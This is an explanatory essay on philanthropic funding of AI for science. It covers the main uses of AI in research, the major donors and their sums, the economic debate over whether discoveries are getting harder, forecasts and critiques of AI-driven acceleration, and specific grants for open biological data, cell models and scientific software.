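# AI for Science as a Philanthropic Priority: What Funders Hope For and Whether AI Speeds Up Discovery

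## What is AI for science, and who pays for it?

AI for science is the use of artificial intelligence to do or assist research in fields other than AI itself, such as biology, chemistry, physics and mathematics. In the 1970s and 1980s researchers wrote early programs such as BACON, which used hand-written rules to search for simple numerical laws relating two variables. From the 1990s scientists trained machine-learning systems for narrow jobs such as classification and diagnosis, and a system that did one job well was rarely useful for another.

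According to *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026), a survey of AI in research, two later events widened the field. In 2017 computer scientists introduced the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's chatbots, and in late 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which gave researchers in every discipline a capable general-purpose system. By 2025 the natural sciences were producing about 80,000 AI-related publications a year, over a quarter more than in 2024. Some of the largest philanthropies in the United States have since turned to funding AI for science, mostly in the hope of curing diseases sooner.

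### Four uses of AI in research

Prediction models, which learn one scientific task from scientific data, are the oldest of the current uses of AI in science. The best-known example is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. That shape largely determines what the protein does in the body and which drugs will bind to it. Working out one structure with laboratory methods such as X-ray crystallography could take months or years, while AlphaFold takes minutes. The name AlphaFold usually refers to AlphaFold2, the 2021 release that transformed the field.

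Far more scientists use AI as an assistant, such as ChatGPT Deep Research or NotebookLM. These assistants are built on large language models, which are AI systems trained on text that can write prose and computer code and answer questions. Researchers use them to find and summarise papers, analyse data, fix code, criticise an argument or polish a manuscript. Unlike AlphaFold, an assistant can do all these jobs, but it acts only on request, and the scientist decides what to do with the answer. Judging by telltale wording, researchers may have used language models in as many as 22% of computer-science papers and about 9% of mathematics papers by September 2024.

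An AI agent carries out multi-step tasks by itself, using tools such as code and search, and in research it can do a whole analysis. Google's Co-Scientist is a team of agents that read the literature, propose hypotheses and experimental protocols, and criticise and revise one another's proposals while a scientist directs them. Robin, from the research organisation FutureHouse, also interprets experimental data and uses them to suggest the next experiment, though people still do the physical work.

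In a partly automated laboratory, software chooses an experiment, robots carry it out in a wet lab (a laboratory for physical work on cells, molecules or materials), and the software reads the result and chooses the next one. ChemAgents, a robotic chemist that runs on an openly available language model, worked this way and drew on 100 automated experiments to settle on the best mixture of five metals for a catalyst. At the drug company Recursion, robots perform millions of experiments a week.

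The boundaries between the four uses are loose. Jedlička treats assistants and agents as points on one scale of autonomy, since ChatGPT Deep Research already carries out long searches without further prompting. The distinctions still matter to donors because the four uses require different resources. Prediction models need large, clean datasets, while an assistant may need little more than a subscription. Agents need computing power and people who can check their output, and a robotic laboratory needs a building and many instruments.

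### Pace, direction and how to measure them

AI might change science in two ways that are easily confused. One is the pace of science, or how fast discoveries arrive. Robin's developers report that it analysed several hundred papers in about 30 minutes, a job they estimate would take a person 294 hours. Here AI makes one step towards an answer much faster without changing the question.

The direction of science is which questions scientists choose to study. For example, the malaria parasite needs a protein called Pfs48/45 to develop inside a mosquito. The leading laboratory methods had failed to reveal the protein's structure until 2022, when researchers obtained it by combining experiments with an AlphaFold prediction. Vaccine designers could then ask which parts of the protein a vaccine should contain, a question that had been very hard to approach. If many laboratories move towards problems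 that AI has made easier to study, and away from problems where it doesn't help, the direction of science changes even if the yearly number of discoveries does not. Scientists can also work through the same questions as before, only faster, without changing direction.

A bottleneck is a slow step that limits a whole research process, however fast the other steps become. Robin's 294 hours of reading come to a little over seven working weeks. If a year of cell experiments follows, cutting the reading to half an hour shortens the project from about 59 weeks to 52, a saving of roughly 12%, and reading even faster would save almost nothing more.

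The bottleneck varies by field. Mahajan and Trefethen (2026), in *Public Data for Health*, a statement of one funder's reasoning, note that researchers in parts of mathematics can check a result without collecting new data, and that AI systems have recently produced new knowledge there. In the study of disease, they expect many of the remaining breakthroughs to need more observations of the world. They add that no single institution may have enough reason to pay for such data. An open dataset is a standard example of what economists call a public good, which many people can use at once but no single user has reason to pay for.

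The relevant quantity for donors is additionality, the part of a result that would not have happened, or not as soon, without the gift. If a foundation pays for a dataset that a government agency would have paid for two years later, the gift's additionality is two years of earlier access.

Measuring the effect of AI on scientists is difficult for a related reason. If chemists who use AI publish more papers than chemists who do not, the tool may be the cause, or well-funded, productive groups may have adopted it first and would have published more anyway. The second possibility is a selection effect, meaning that users and non-users already differed before anyone used the tool.

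One common remedy is difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. With invented numbers, say that laboratories with a new tool went from 10 papers a year to 16, while laboratories without it went from 8 to 11. A plain comparison at the end gives the tool credit for 5 papers. The method subtracts one change from the other:

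effect = (16 − 10) − (11 − 8) = 3 papers a year.

This comparison removes the initial two-paper lead and anything that raised output equally in both groups. The estimate is valid only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool. If output was already growing faster in the laboratories that adopted the tool, the estimate is too high, so careful studies also compare the two groups' trends in the years before the tool arrived.

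### Who gives

The largest new funder is the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company behind ChatGPT. After OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the foundation held a stake in the business worth about $130 billion. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* announced that the foundation would commit $25 billion to health and curing diseases, and to AI resilience, the foundation's term for preparing society for the problems that more capable AI brings. An unstated part of the $25 billion will therefore go to work that is not AI for science.

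In March 2026 the OpenAI Foundation set a goal of investing at least $1 billion over the next twelve months. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, its chair, Taylor, spread that sum across life sciences, jobs and the economy, AI resilience and community programmes, and counted some of it towards the $25 billion. By early December the foundation had approved $1 billion in grants within eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). It had given away about $41 million in all of 2025.

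Almost all of the OpenAI Foundation's wealth is in OpenAI shares and rights to shares. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) reports figures from the foundation's 2025 tax filing, which the New York Times obtained. At the end of that year, the foundation held about $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares. These holdings made it the largest charity in the United States by assets, ahead of Harvard University and the Gates Foundation. It had started the year with about $14 million.

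A foundation's legal form affects how quickly it must pay out such a fortune. US law requires a private foundation to pay out roughly 5% of its investment assets each year, which on $167 billion would be more than $8 billion. The legal scholar Aprill concludes in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* that the OpenAI Foundation still qualifies as a public charity, a category to which that rule doesn't generally apply.

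Priscilla Chan, a paediatrician, and Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, also fund their giving with company shares, in their case Meta's. They have pledged 99% of their lifetime wealth. For a decade their organisation, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, paid for schools and immigration reform as well as science. In November 2025 they moved most of their giving to Biohub, their network of biology institutes. *An update from our founders* describes Biohub as their "primary philanthropic effort" from then on. *Mark Zuckerberg, Priscilla Chan shift philanthropy focus* (Ortutay, 2025) reports that the couple had given $4 billion to basic science since 2016 and that Biohub expected an operating budget of about $1 billion a year. Biohub does much of its research in its own institutes in Redwood City, San Francisco, Chicago and New York, so a large part of this money is not granted to anyone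 else.

Four other funders come up often, and each has a different source of money. The Simons Foundation in New York has an endowment created by the mathematician and hedge-fund manager Jim Simons and his wife Marilyn. An endowment is a fund whose investment returns pay for an organization's work each year. The foundation has long supported mathematics and the physical sciences, and it runs its own institute for computational research, the Flatiron Institute. AI was the theme of its 2026 science summit, and Simons Foundation's *At the Simons Science Summit* (2026) describes a keynote by a Google DeepMind researcher whose systems produce some of the world's most accurate weather forecasts. Schmidt Sciences spends the private fortune of Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and his wife Wendy, which also began as a stake in a company.

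Google.org is Google's charitable arm, so its budget depends on what the company decides to give. Renaissance Philanthropy has no comparable fortune. It designs funds around particular scientific goals and persuades several donors to pool their money in each.

These categories mix in practice, so headline totals need some care. In October 2026 Biohub's *Open data for predictive AI models of biology* (2026) announced a joint investment of $1.8 billion in open biological data. Biohub had committed $500 million. Google DeepMind, its sister company Isomorphic Labs and Meta, which all have an interest in the results, added a combined $300 million, and Renaissance Philanthropy agreed to help find more donors. The US Department of Energy promised more than $500 million over five years through the Genesis Mission, the federal government's own AI-for-science programme. These commitments come to about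 $1.3 billion. The National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of medical research, accounts for the rest by contributing existing datasets, which were produced with more than $500 million of earlier federal spending.

### How large these sums are

Private donors have funded science in the United States for more than a century. John D. Rockefeller founded a medical research institute in 1901 with $200,000, and a year later Andrew Carnegie endowed a scientific institution with $10 million. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, one of the biggest established funders, recently spent about $4.6 billion on research and science education over five years (Conn and Laney, 2025, *Science Philanthropy Giving Guide*). Biohub's budget is already similar, at roughly $1 billion a year.

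*Science Philanthropy's Implications for American Leadership in Innovation*, a recent article in Issues in Science and Technology, estimates that philanthropy supplied about $22.4 billion (in 2025 dollars) for basic and applied research at American universities and nonprofit institutes in the 2022 fiscal year. That was just over 20% of all such funding. The federal government supplied $53.6 billion to the same institutions. About $16.7 billion of the philanthropic money was current giving. The other $5.7 billion or so is an estimate of what universities spent from endowments left by past donors, based on the assumption that such gifts cover a quarter of the research universities pay for themselves.

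The $1 billion from the OpenAI Foundation and the $1 billion a year from Biohub together equal about 9% of that total. The share for AI in science is lower, because some of the OpenAI money goes to jobs, communities and AI safety, and Biohub also does biology that needs no AI. The same $2 billion is under 4% of the federal contribution, and an even smaller share of the $806 billion that the United States spent on all research and development in 2021, which includes product development, where industry concentrates its money.

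The longer-term commitments are much larger. The OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion commitment exceeds all American philanthropic giving to basic and applied research in 2022. Spread evenly over ten years, it would add $2.5 billion a year, about a ninth of the 2022 total, although part of that would go to AI resilience. The foundation's assets at the end of 2025 equalled more than seven years of such giving at the 2022 rate, and their value will rise or fall with one company's share price.

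## What do funders hope to achieve, and why do they think gifts are needed?

Funders justify spending on this scale by arguing, roughly, that each new discovery takes more research than the last, that AI could bring the amount needed back down, and that companies and governments will not pay for everything this requires. Google's charity, Google.org, treats the first claim as fact, stating in *We’re announcing the 12 recipients of our AI for Science fund* that "the pace of new discovery is actually slowing". Economists have evidence for something close to this, though they disagree about what it means.

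### Are discoveries getting more expensive?

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split the growth of a technology into two parts:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers.

If a technology keeps improving by the same percentage each year while more and more people work on it, each of them must be contributing less. Computer chips are the clearest case. For decades, manufacturers doubled the number of components on a chip about every two years, a pattern called Moore's law. By the 2010s, each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity had fallen by more than 94%. The decline was milder for medicines, where newly approved drugs per unit of research effort fell by about 3.5% a year between 1970 and 2015, or roughly 80% in total.

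The same work suggests that research productivity across the economy halves about every 13 years, according to *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a paper sceptical of long-range AI forecasts. At that rate, a country has to double its research effort every 13 years just to keep growing at the same pace.

Whether science seems to be slowing depends heavily on how one counts ideas. Bloom and colleagues measure progress in chips by percentage growth, but each doubling adds as many components as all the earlier ones put together. Counted in components, a chip researcher today achieves vastly more than one in 1971. Counting drug approvals, meanwhile, gives a cure the same weight as a slightly better blood-pressure pill. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) reports further disputes. Some economists think ideas are becoming cheaper to produce, while others think research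 is as efficient as ever but recent inventions are less disruptive than earlier ones. The evidence that research effort has risen steeply is much stronger than the evidence that science is slowing.

One explanation for the rising cost is what the economist Benjamin Jones (not the Jones who worked with Bloom) calls the "burden of knowledge". Each generation of scientists has more to learn before it can add anything, so people train for longer, specialise more narrowly and need bigger teams. Narrow specialists are also less likely to combine ideas from distant fields.

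The explanation matters to donors because it affects what AI could do about the problem. If scientists are slow because they have too much to read, a system that has already read the literature addresses the cause directly. Faster reading would help much less if earlier scientists made the easy discoveries and each remaining one needs more experiments.

### How AI might bring the cost down

Funders have recently come to expect AI to bring savings in searching, predicting and analysing. Dorothy Chou, director of public engagement at Google DeepMind, explains in Renaissance Philanthropy's *Funding the Future of Science* that a few years ago, applying advanced AI to a scientific problem meant custom engineering for each field. She says current models can apply what they have learned across biological, chemical and physical systems, which spreads the cost of building them over many more uses.

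Biohub's plan centres on prediction. Its *Launching the first large-scale scientific initiative combining frontier AI with frontier biology* describes digital models of cells on which scientists could run virtual experiments. A biologist might try thousands of possible drugs on a model and test only the few most promising in the lab. Biohub plans to have 10,000 GPUs, the chips used to train AI, by 2028. It also says computation alone won't be enough, because nobody has yet measured how most kinds of cell respond to most interventions.

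In a more ambitious version of the argument, AI replaces researchers as well as experiments. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) considers artificial researchers as capable as human ones and cheap to run, and suggests that multiplying their number by 20 might be easier than adding the same number of human researchers. In the equation above, a twentyfold rise in researchers would offset about 4.3 halvings of research productivity, or about 56 years of decline at one halving every 13 years.

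That calculation is optimistic in two ways. It assumes that the artificial researchers can do every part of the job, including physical experiments. It also assumes that productivity declines with time, however much research is done. If productivity instead falls because scientists use up the easier ideas, faster discovery will use them up sooner and shorten the reprieve.

### Why companies and governments leave gaps

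Suppose a dataset would cost $20 million to produce and be worth $1 million to each of 100 laboratories. It would be worth five times its cost, but no single laboratory would have reason to pay for it. A company that did pay could keep the data secret, leaving the other 99 laboratories without it, or publish the data and lose $19 million. The numbers are invented, but the situation is common. Mahajan and Trefethen's case for the OpenAI Foundation's spending on health data rests on this problem.

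Failed drugs are another example. A company that abandons a drug has a long file of animal tests, manufacturing details and letters from the regulator, very little of which is ever published. Other companies could avoid the same mistakes by reading the file, but its owner gains nothing by releasing it. One of the foundation's grants will test whether a nonprofit, CTD Commons, can acquire and publish such files.

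Funders' favourite precedent is the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures started in 1971 that Google DeepMind later used to train AlphaFold. Chou and a colleague, Zoë Brammer, argue in Renaissance Philanthropy's *Rethinking AI for Science Funding* that gifts and public money should fund similar archives for genomics, materials and climate. Chou points out that AlphaFold's developers also had a patient, interdisciplinary research culture and a clear measure of success from CASP, a recurring contest in protein-structure prediction. A similar archive may not lead to a comparable advance in a field where scientists can't agree on what a good prediction looks like.

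The expected scale of the new datasets is another argument for gifts. Max Jaderberg, the president of Isomorphic Labs, says in Biohub's *International, cross-sector collaboration commits nearly $2 billion to build foundational data* (2026) that no single organisation can produce the necessary data today. The companies that joined that effort expect something in return. Biohub's head of science, Alex Rives, told Constantin (2026), in *Meta, Google DeepMind and the US back Biohub’s $1.8bn AI biology push*, that "we have to have some incentive for commercial players." An incentive such as early access would make the data less of a public good while it lasted.

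The same reasoning applies to shared software, since serving another user costs almost nothing once the software is written. Neglected diseases are different, although funders often list them alongside open data. A drug for a tropical infection isn't a public good in the strict sense, because its maker can refuse to supply anyone who doesn't pay. The problem is that most of the patients are poor. According to Chou, the market for such drugs is too small for venture capital, and the work is too applied for an ordinary research grant.

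Chou thinks that governments should pay for open datasets, but says that public funders have "largely abdicated this role in recent years". This view of the government's role fits the standard economic account, set out in Murray's *Evaluating the Role of Science Philanthropy in American Research Universities* (2013), in which governments pay for the earliest research and industry for the later, more applied stages. Chou also thinks that philanthropy can act faster than a government agency and tolerate more uncertainty than most investors. *A Vision for the Future of Science Philanthropy*, an essay by Sloan Foundation staff in Issues in Science and Technology, adds that a foundation with a permanent endowment can wait decades for a result. It can also organise a programme around a problem, whereas federal agencies mostly divide their money by discipline. The essay's example is the Sloan Digital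 Sky Survey, a project to map the sky whose astronomers, with the foundation's encouragement, regularly release all their data.

Donors do not always look for gaps in funding. Murray contrasts two gifts. Paul Allen and Nathan Myhrvold, both formerly of Microsoft, gave more than $30 million for a telescope to search for signals from extraterrestrial civilisations, work that governments were reluctant to support. David Koch gave the Massachusetts Institute of Technology $100 million, half of it for a new cancer institute, in a field where government and industry were already spending heavily. Murray found that gifts to American universities were concentrated in applied medical research and in a small number of institutions. Some donors do fill gaps, as the Gates Foundation did when its spending on malaria transformed a poorly funded field. The public-goods argument therefore gives donors a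 good reason to fund an open dataset but a much weaker reason to fund another cancer centre, whether or not the centre uses AI.

### The stated aims and their dates

Chan and Zuckerberg announced the most famous goal in 2016, which was to cure, prevent, or manage all diseases. Biohub's *Supporting Scientific Research to Cure, Prevent, or Manage All Diseases* gives the deadline as within their children's lifetime, or by the end of the century. The couple expected to spend billions of dollars over decades and asked for patience, because the necessary tools would take years to build. The goal is easier than it sounds because it includes managing diseases. HIV would already count as a success, since most patients can now control it with daily pills.

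By November 2025 Zuckerberg and Chan thought that advances in AI might let scientists reach the goal "much sooner", but they didn't name a new date. At the same time, Biohub suggested that its systems might eventually deliver "decades of discoveries in months".

Google.org started with $20 million in November 2024. It said the twelve teams it chose would use AI to "achieve in years what used to take decades". In February 2026 Google (2026) offered another $30 million to projects capable of "Nobel-level breakthroughs". These slogans are hard to check, but some funded projects have easily measured aims. Spore.Bio, a French company, wants to cut the time needed to detect dangerous drug-resistant bacteria from days to under an hour.

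The boldest forecast came from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, rather than from a foundation. In October 2024 he predicted that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* quotes the prediction in full and calls it an inspiring vision.

The forecast period in *Machines of Loving Grace* begins only when "powerful AI" arrives. Amodei defines this as a system more capable than a Nobel laureate in most fields, able to work alone for days or weeks and direct laboratory equipment, and running as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei argues that more than half of all progress in biology comes from a small number of tools and insights, such as CRISPR gene editing, which appear about once a year. Amodei thinks that many more talented researchers could make such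 discoveries at least ten times as often, for three main reasons. First, the same few people tend to make them repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters. Second, many came years later than they could have. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a general editing tool. Third, most of these discoveries do not depend on one another, so scientists could pursue them in parallel.

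Amodei accepts that cells grow at a fixed speed, that data are often missing and that clinical trials take years. He argues that intelligence finds ways around such limits over time, for instance by inventing a laboratory test that replaces an animal experiment. That is plausible for some limits, but his forecast depends on how long each would take to get around, and the essay gives no estimate of this.

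Since then Amodei has kept the forecast and made its starting date more definite. In June, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI was likely if existing trends continued for another year or two, which would put the end of the forecast period between about 2032 and 2038. In September, Amodei (2026) said in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, counting from the present, while also calling for slower gains in AI capabilities. Two months later, in a video for investors ahead of Anthropic's stock-market listing, Amodei said that AI could solve four major diseases in under ten years, as EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* reports. Amodei had an obvious interest in making such a forecast while selling shares in an AI company, but had been making it since well before the sale.

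### Three hopes, and what would test them

When funders talk about accelerating science, they usually mean some mix of more discoveries, discoveries in neglected areas, and wider access to research tools, any of which can happen without the others.

Of the things funders hope for, more discoveries are the hardest to measure. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* counts at least five ways of measuring research productivity and finds that they do not move together. Paper and citation counts change first when scientists adopt AI, but a scientist can publish more without finding out more. Better evidence would be more results that other people can check and use, such as approved medicines, working materials or solved problems, from the same money and staff. The increase should be larger in fields that took up AI early than in similar fields that did not. If the number of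 papers multiplied for ten or fifteen years while these other measures stayed on their old trends, AI would not have met this hope. A few years of data would show little in medicine, where a drug commonly takes a decade to reach patients, but an answer should come much sooner in mathematics.

A neglected area may be a subject that scientists have hardly explored, such as a little-known gene, or a disease that mostly affects poor people, such as a tropical infection. If AI helps these areas, their share of papers, grants and trials should rise as the tools spread, compared with areas where the tools are of no use. A flat or falling share would count against the hope, even if the total amount of research on neglected areas grew.

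Economist Joshua Gans's theoretical models, described in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), give some reason for doubt. In these models, AI fills in the space between things scientists already know. Moderately capable AI makes well-understood subjects easier to work on, so scientists stay in them, and only very capable AI leads them to work further from what is already known.

Funders' own selection rules may have the same effect. Chou looks for "AI-shaped" problems, ideally ones with large amounts of unused data, scientists willing to share it, and affordable laboratory tests. Neglected subjects often have little data, and some donors address this by paying for the data first. Google.org is funding a United Nations conservation centre that will use language models to search millions of records and map where each of the 350,000 known plant species grows.

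Supporters of wider access have the most impressive numbers so far. *Google.org's $20 million fund for AI and science* (Johnson, 2024) reported that more than 2 million researchers had used AlphaFold. By February 2026, *AI is transforming science* (Manyika and Hassabis, 2026) reported that AlphaFold's free database had more than 3 million users in over 190 countries. More than a third of these users were in low- and middle-income countries. Manyika and Hassabis, who are senior figures at Google and Google DeepMind, mention Malaysian scientists studying the deadly infection melioidosis and Indian scientists breeding soybeans that resist a fungal rot.

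These figures show that the tool has spread, but they don't distinguish a student who looked up one protein from a team that built a project on the answer. The hope would be confirmed if scientists in poorer countries began to lead a larger share of important results after the tools became free. If use spread everywhere but those results still came from the same rich laboratories, the constraint would probably be something other than access to the tools, such as reagents, instruments or salaries.

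### Is the problem really a lack of tools?

Tim Requarth, a neuroscientist and journalist, thinks funders have misdiagnosed the slowdown, which he blames on the way institutions pay and judge scientists (*AI won't fix a broken system*, 2026). Britain's main public research funder approves only about 19% of applications. One former official estimated that American scientists spend roughly 45% of their time on administration. They are on average 45 years old when they win their first major independent grant. Universities judge scientists on papers, grants and citations, so scientists pick safe projects that will produce papers on schedule. In a 2015 survey of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, 69% said the pursuit of quick results had too much influence on the direction of research.

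Requarth expects a scientist in this position to use a faster tool to produce more safe papers. He borrows the image of a road that slows down at a tollbooth, where extra lanes make no difference. He accepts that AI has produced real advances in protein biology and nuclear fusion, where people built systems for particular scientific problems. But he doubts that giving everyone general-purpose AI will speed up science as a whole.

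Chou complains about "legacy funding structures" and says that both universities and parts of the AI industry reward researchers for staying in simulation, where papers are easy to produce. The proposed remedies are grants that cover laboratory tests without requiring a detailed justification in advance, and a shared database of negative results. Chou and Brammer also want donors and governments to absorb the early risk of new science companies, which often need $5 million to $10 million to reach a first proof of concept, so that investors can follow. Other donors create their own institutions, and the Sloan essay points to the Simons Foundation's Flatiron Institute. It also describes Scialogs, meetings where young scientists from different fields quickly propose joint projects and several foundations fund the best.

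This reply holds for the scientists donors support. A foundation can spare its own grantees these obstacles, but it can't shorten a federal application form or change how a university awards tenure. Each new grant competition also gives applicants another proposal to write.

Requarth's diagnosis is also incomplete. Companies did much of the research behind Moore's law, and their engineers had no tenure committees or government grant forms to worry about, but their productivity still fell by a factor of 18. Academic pressures cannot explain that decline, so something about the problems themselves must have become harder.

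Some of Amodei's evidence, however, supports Requarth's argument better than Amodei's own. *Machines of Loving Grace* notes that a lack of support from other scientists delayed promising work for years, and gives the inventor of mRNA vaccines as an example. The inventor already had the right idea, so more intelligence would have helped only if it had also persuaded funders.

If a lack of tools holds science back, ordinary university laboratories should produce more checkable results once they have AI, even if grant rules stay the same. If the grant rules are the problem, the gains should appear mainly in places like Biohub's own institutes, where scientists depend less on winning the next grant.

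## What does the money pay for?

Many projects that donors now support copy some part of how AlphaFold was developed. Its developers had a large public archive of correct answers to train it on and a fair test to show that it worked, but most fields of science have neither.

### How AlphaFold came about

The Protein Data Bank began with seven structures. Over the next five decades, laboratories around the world added the structures they worked out, and leading journals came to require this before publishing a paper. By 2020 the archive held about 170,000 structures in a shared format. In training, AlphaFold predicted a protein's shape from its sequence, a program measured how far the prediction was from the shape in the archive, and the training process slightly adjusted the system's internal settings to reduce the error. AlphaFold has tens of millions of these settings, so with only a few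 hundred examples it could have memorised the answers without learning anything useful about other proteins.

AlphaFold also used public databases of protein sequences, which are far larger than the archive because reading a sequence is cheap. These databases hold versions of the same protein from many species. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often comes with a compensating mutation in the other. Pairs of amino acids that change together are therefore clues to which parts of the chain lie close to each other.

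The fair test was CASP, a protein structure prediction contest held every two years since 1994. Its organisers ask experimenters for proteins whose shapes they have worked out, or soon will, but have not published. Teams see only the sequences and submit predictions by a deadline, and independent assessors compare these with the laboratory results. The shapes are kept secret because a modeller who had seen them could adjust a method to fit them without improving its predictions for proteins nobody has studied.

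CASP also scored every team on the same scale, from 0 to 100, based on how many amino acids a prediction puts close to their true positions. On the hardest proteins, the best team's median score was about 40 in 2016, just under 60 in 2018, when the first AlphaFold took part, and 87 in 2020, when AlphaFold2 did. Across all the proteins in the 2020 contest, AlphaFold2's median was about 92, and scientists informally treat a score near 90 as comparable to an experimental result. Biologists had good reason to believe the result because Google DeepMind had neither chosen the proteins nor scored the predictions.

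Repeating this would cost about $17 billion in laboratory work, based on a common rough estimate of $100,000 to determine each of the 170,000 structures. Biologists wanted the structures for their own research, not to train an AI system, and public grants paid for most of the work. The archive only had to collect, check and store the results. A donor who wants a training set for a new field must either pay for the measurements or persuade many laboratories to pool theirs. Biohub (2026) emphasises pooling, crediting the archive's importance to the researchers around the world who organised and contributed to it.

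### Public Data for Health

The OpenAI Foundation announced its Public Data for Health programme in September 2026, with more than $125 million in first grants to nonprofits and universities. Mahajan and Trefethen say the foundation looks for data that are connected, scarce or direct. They expect most of the datasets it funds to have one or two of these properties and very few to have all three. Connected data cover several steps of a biological process, whereas most existing datasets cover only one part.

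One of the grants goes to OpenADMET, which comes closest to copying the AlphaFold approach. ADMET stands for absorption, distribution, metabolism, excretion and toxicity, which cover what the body does to a drug and how the drug can harm the body. About 90% of drug candidates fail in clinical trials, and Mahajan and Trefethen say this is often because these properties are hard to predict. OpenADMET will produce open datasets and run blinded competitions that researchers anywhere can enter. If a model could reliably identify molecules that the liver will break down within minutes, chemists could drop them before paying for animal tests.

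The project could fall short even if the models score well. Chemists can make far more small molecules than anyone can test, and a model trained on some chemical families may mislead them about a new one. Much of the data on drug properties comes from experiments on cells and enzymes, so a model may predict the results of those experiments very well but the effects in patients only fairly well. Many drugs also reach the right tissue at a safe dose and still don't help because the theory of the disease behind them was wrong, a problem that better ADMET predictions would not fix.

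The nonprofit CTD Commons wants to publish the files of abandoned drugs and has no prediction contest. It is named after the Common Technical Document, the dossier a company compiles on a drug for regulators. Josh Morrison, who leads the project, expects it to reduce duplicated work and cost. Language models should make the files more useful, since a person could hardly read hundreds of dossiers to find one kind of side effect.

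The grant pays to find out whether companies will release the files, which is the main uncertainty. Companies are probably most willing to release files on drugs they consider worthless, and least willing to release files on drugs they might revive or sell. The resulting collection would give a distorted picture of why drugs fail, though it could still help a team avoid a known danger.

The largest of the three grants goes to the University of North Carolina (UNC) for data on personalised cancer vaccines. ABC7's *OpenAI foundation gifts UNC Lineberger a $40M grant for research* (2026) gives the amount as $40 million. Mutations in a tumour can change its proteins, and cells display fragments of their proteins on their surface. The immune system can recognise a changed fragment, called a neoantigen, and attack the tumour. To design a vaccine for one patient, scientists sequence the tumour and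 predict which changed fragments will appear on its surface. They rarely check the prediction, because it is difficult and expensive to measure directly which fragments are on the surface and how strongly the patient's immune cells react to each one.

UNC will make both measurements on hundreds of tumours from several types of cancer and publish the anonymised results. Of the three projects, this one fits the foundation's test best, because scientists will observe the tumour's surface directly instead of inferring it from the sequence, few such data exist, and the dataset will connect each mutation to the immune response it provokes. If UNC measures 400 tumours, the grant comes to $100,000 per tumour, roughly the price of a protein structure.

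The dataset will still be tiny compared with the Protein Data Bank. The molecules that display the fragments come in thousands of inherited variants, so a few hundred patients will provide little data on the rarer ones. A strong immune reaction also doesn't guarantee that a tumour will shrink, so better predictions might lead to vaccines that perform perfectly in blood tests but help patients less than hoped.

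### Biohub's model of the cell

Biohub's Virtual Biology Initiative began in April 2026 with $500 million over five years. Biohub wants to collect enough data to train digital models of cells that scientists can run experiments on. About $100 million will pay for research at other institutions. Biohub will spend the other $400 million itself, on producing data and developing better ways to measure cells. These include cryo-electron tomography, which shows the inside of a cell in near-atomic detail, and new microscopes meant to follow millions or billions of cells in living tissue.

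Most current datasets cover about a billion cells, Alex Rives of Biohub says in Axios' *Zuckerberg-backed Biohub bets $500M on AI biology* (2026), and he hopes for at least ten times as many. Simple arithmetic shows why a billion is a small number here. Humans have about 20,000 genes that code for proteins. Switching off each gene in turn takes 20,000 experiments in a single type of cell, and a billion cells would provide 50,000 for each. Many diseases involve several genes at once, however, and there are about 200 million possible pairs:

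20,000 × 19,999 ÷ 2 ≈ 200 million.

A billion cells spread across every pair would give five cells per experiment, which is far too few because single-cell measurements are noisy. Ten billion would give 50, but still in only one cell type at one moment. No affordable dataset can cover all the combinations, so a useful model must learn rules that hold for untested ones.

According to Axios, Rives says that the usefulness of a model's predictions increases exponentially with the amount of data. Experience with language models suggests slower gains, since each improvement of the same size has usually required several times as much data as the one before. Models of cells may behave differently, but a donor would be wise to plan for the slower pattern.

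Predictions about cells are also harder to grade than predictions about proteins. Most proteins in CASP have one main shape that a laboratory can determine, while a cell's response to a drug depends on its type, the dose, the time since treatment and the cells around it. Two laboratories that run the same experiment can get different numbers for purely technical reasons, and a model may learn these differences along with the biology. Biohub and its partners are therefore agreeing on shared standards and common identifiers so that researchers can combine datasets and access them in one place, which may matter as much as the number of cells measured.

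Many of the laboratories that will produce the data already work together. The Human Cell Atlas, a project to map every kind of human cell, has more than 3,900 members in over 100 countries, and Biohub's earlier Billion Cells Project coordinates 17 research projects. Biohub has promised to make the data open, but Constantin reports that companies that help pay will have exclusive access for the first year.

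### Shared software

Scientists do much of their computing with open-source software, which other scientists write and give away. Grants usually reward new findings, so someone who spends a year fixing errors in a widely used program has little to show a funding committee. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Open Source for Science Fund Launches to Power AI-Driven Discovery* (2026) announced a fund for this work in May 2026, with $20 million from Biohub and Wellcome, a British health-research foundation. The fund, which is starting with the life sciences, offers up to $250,000 for a specialised tool that researchers already use and up to $1 million for a general library that many other programs depend on.

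An improvement to a popular software library helps every laboratory that uses it. The fund also wants to adapt the most important scientific programs so that AI agents can run them reliably, because most scientific software was written for people, who can read a confusing manual or guess what an error message means.

The $20 million total is modest for the task, enough for 20 of the largest grants or 80 of the smaller ones. An earlier Chan Zuckerberg Initiative programme, run by the same team, gave $58 million to more than 230 software projects over six rounds, or about $250,000 each. That pays one engineer for a year or two, but the software still needs maintenance afterwards. Renaissance Philanthropy credits the earlier programme with measurable impact, but the only figures it gives are for money spent and projects supported.

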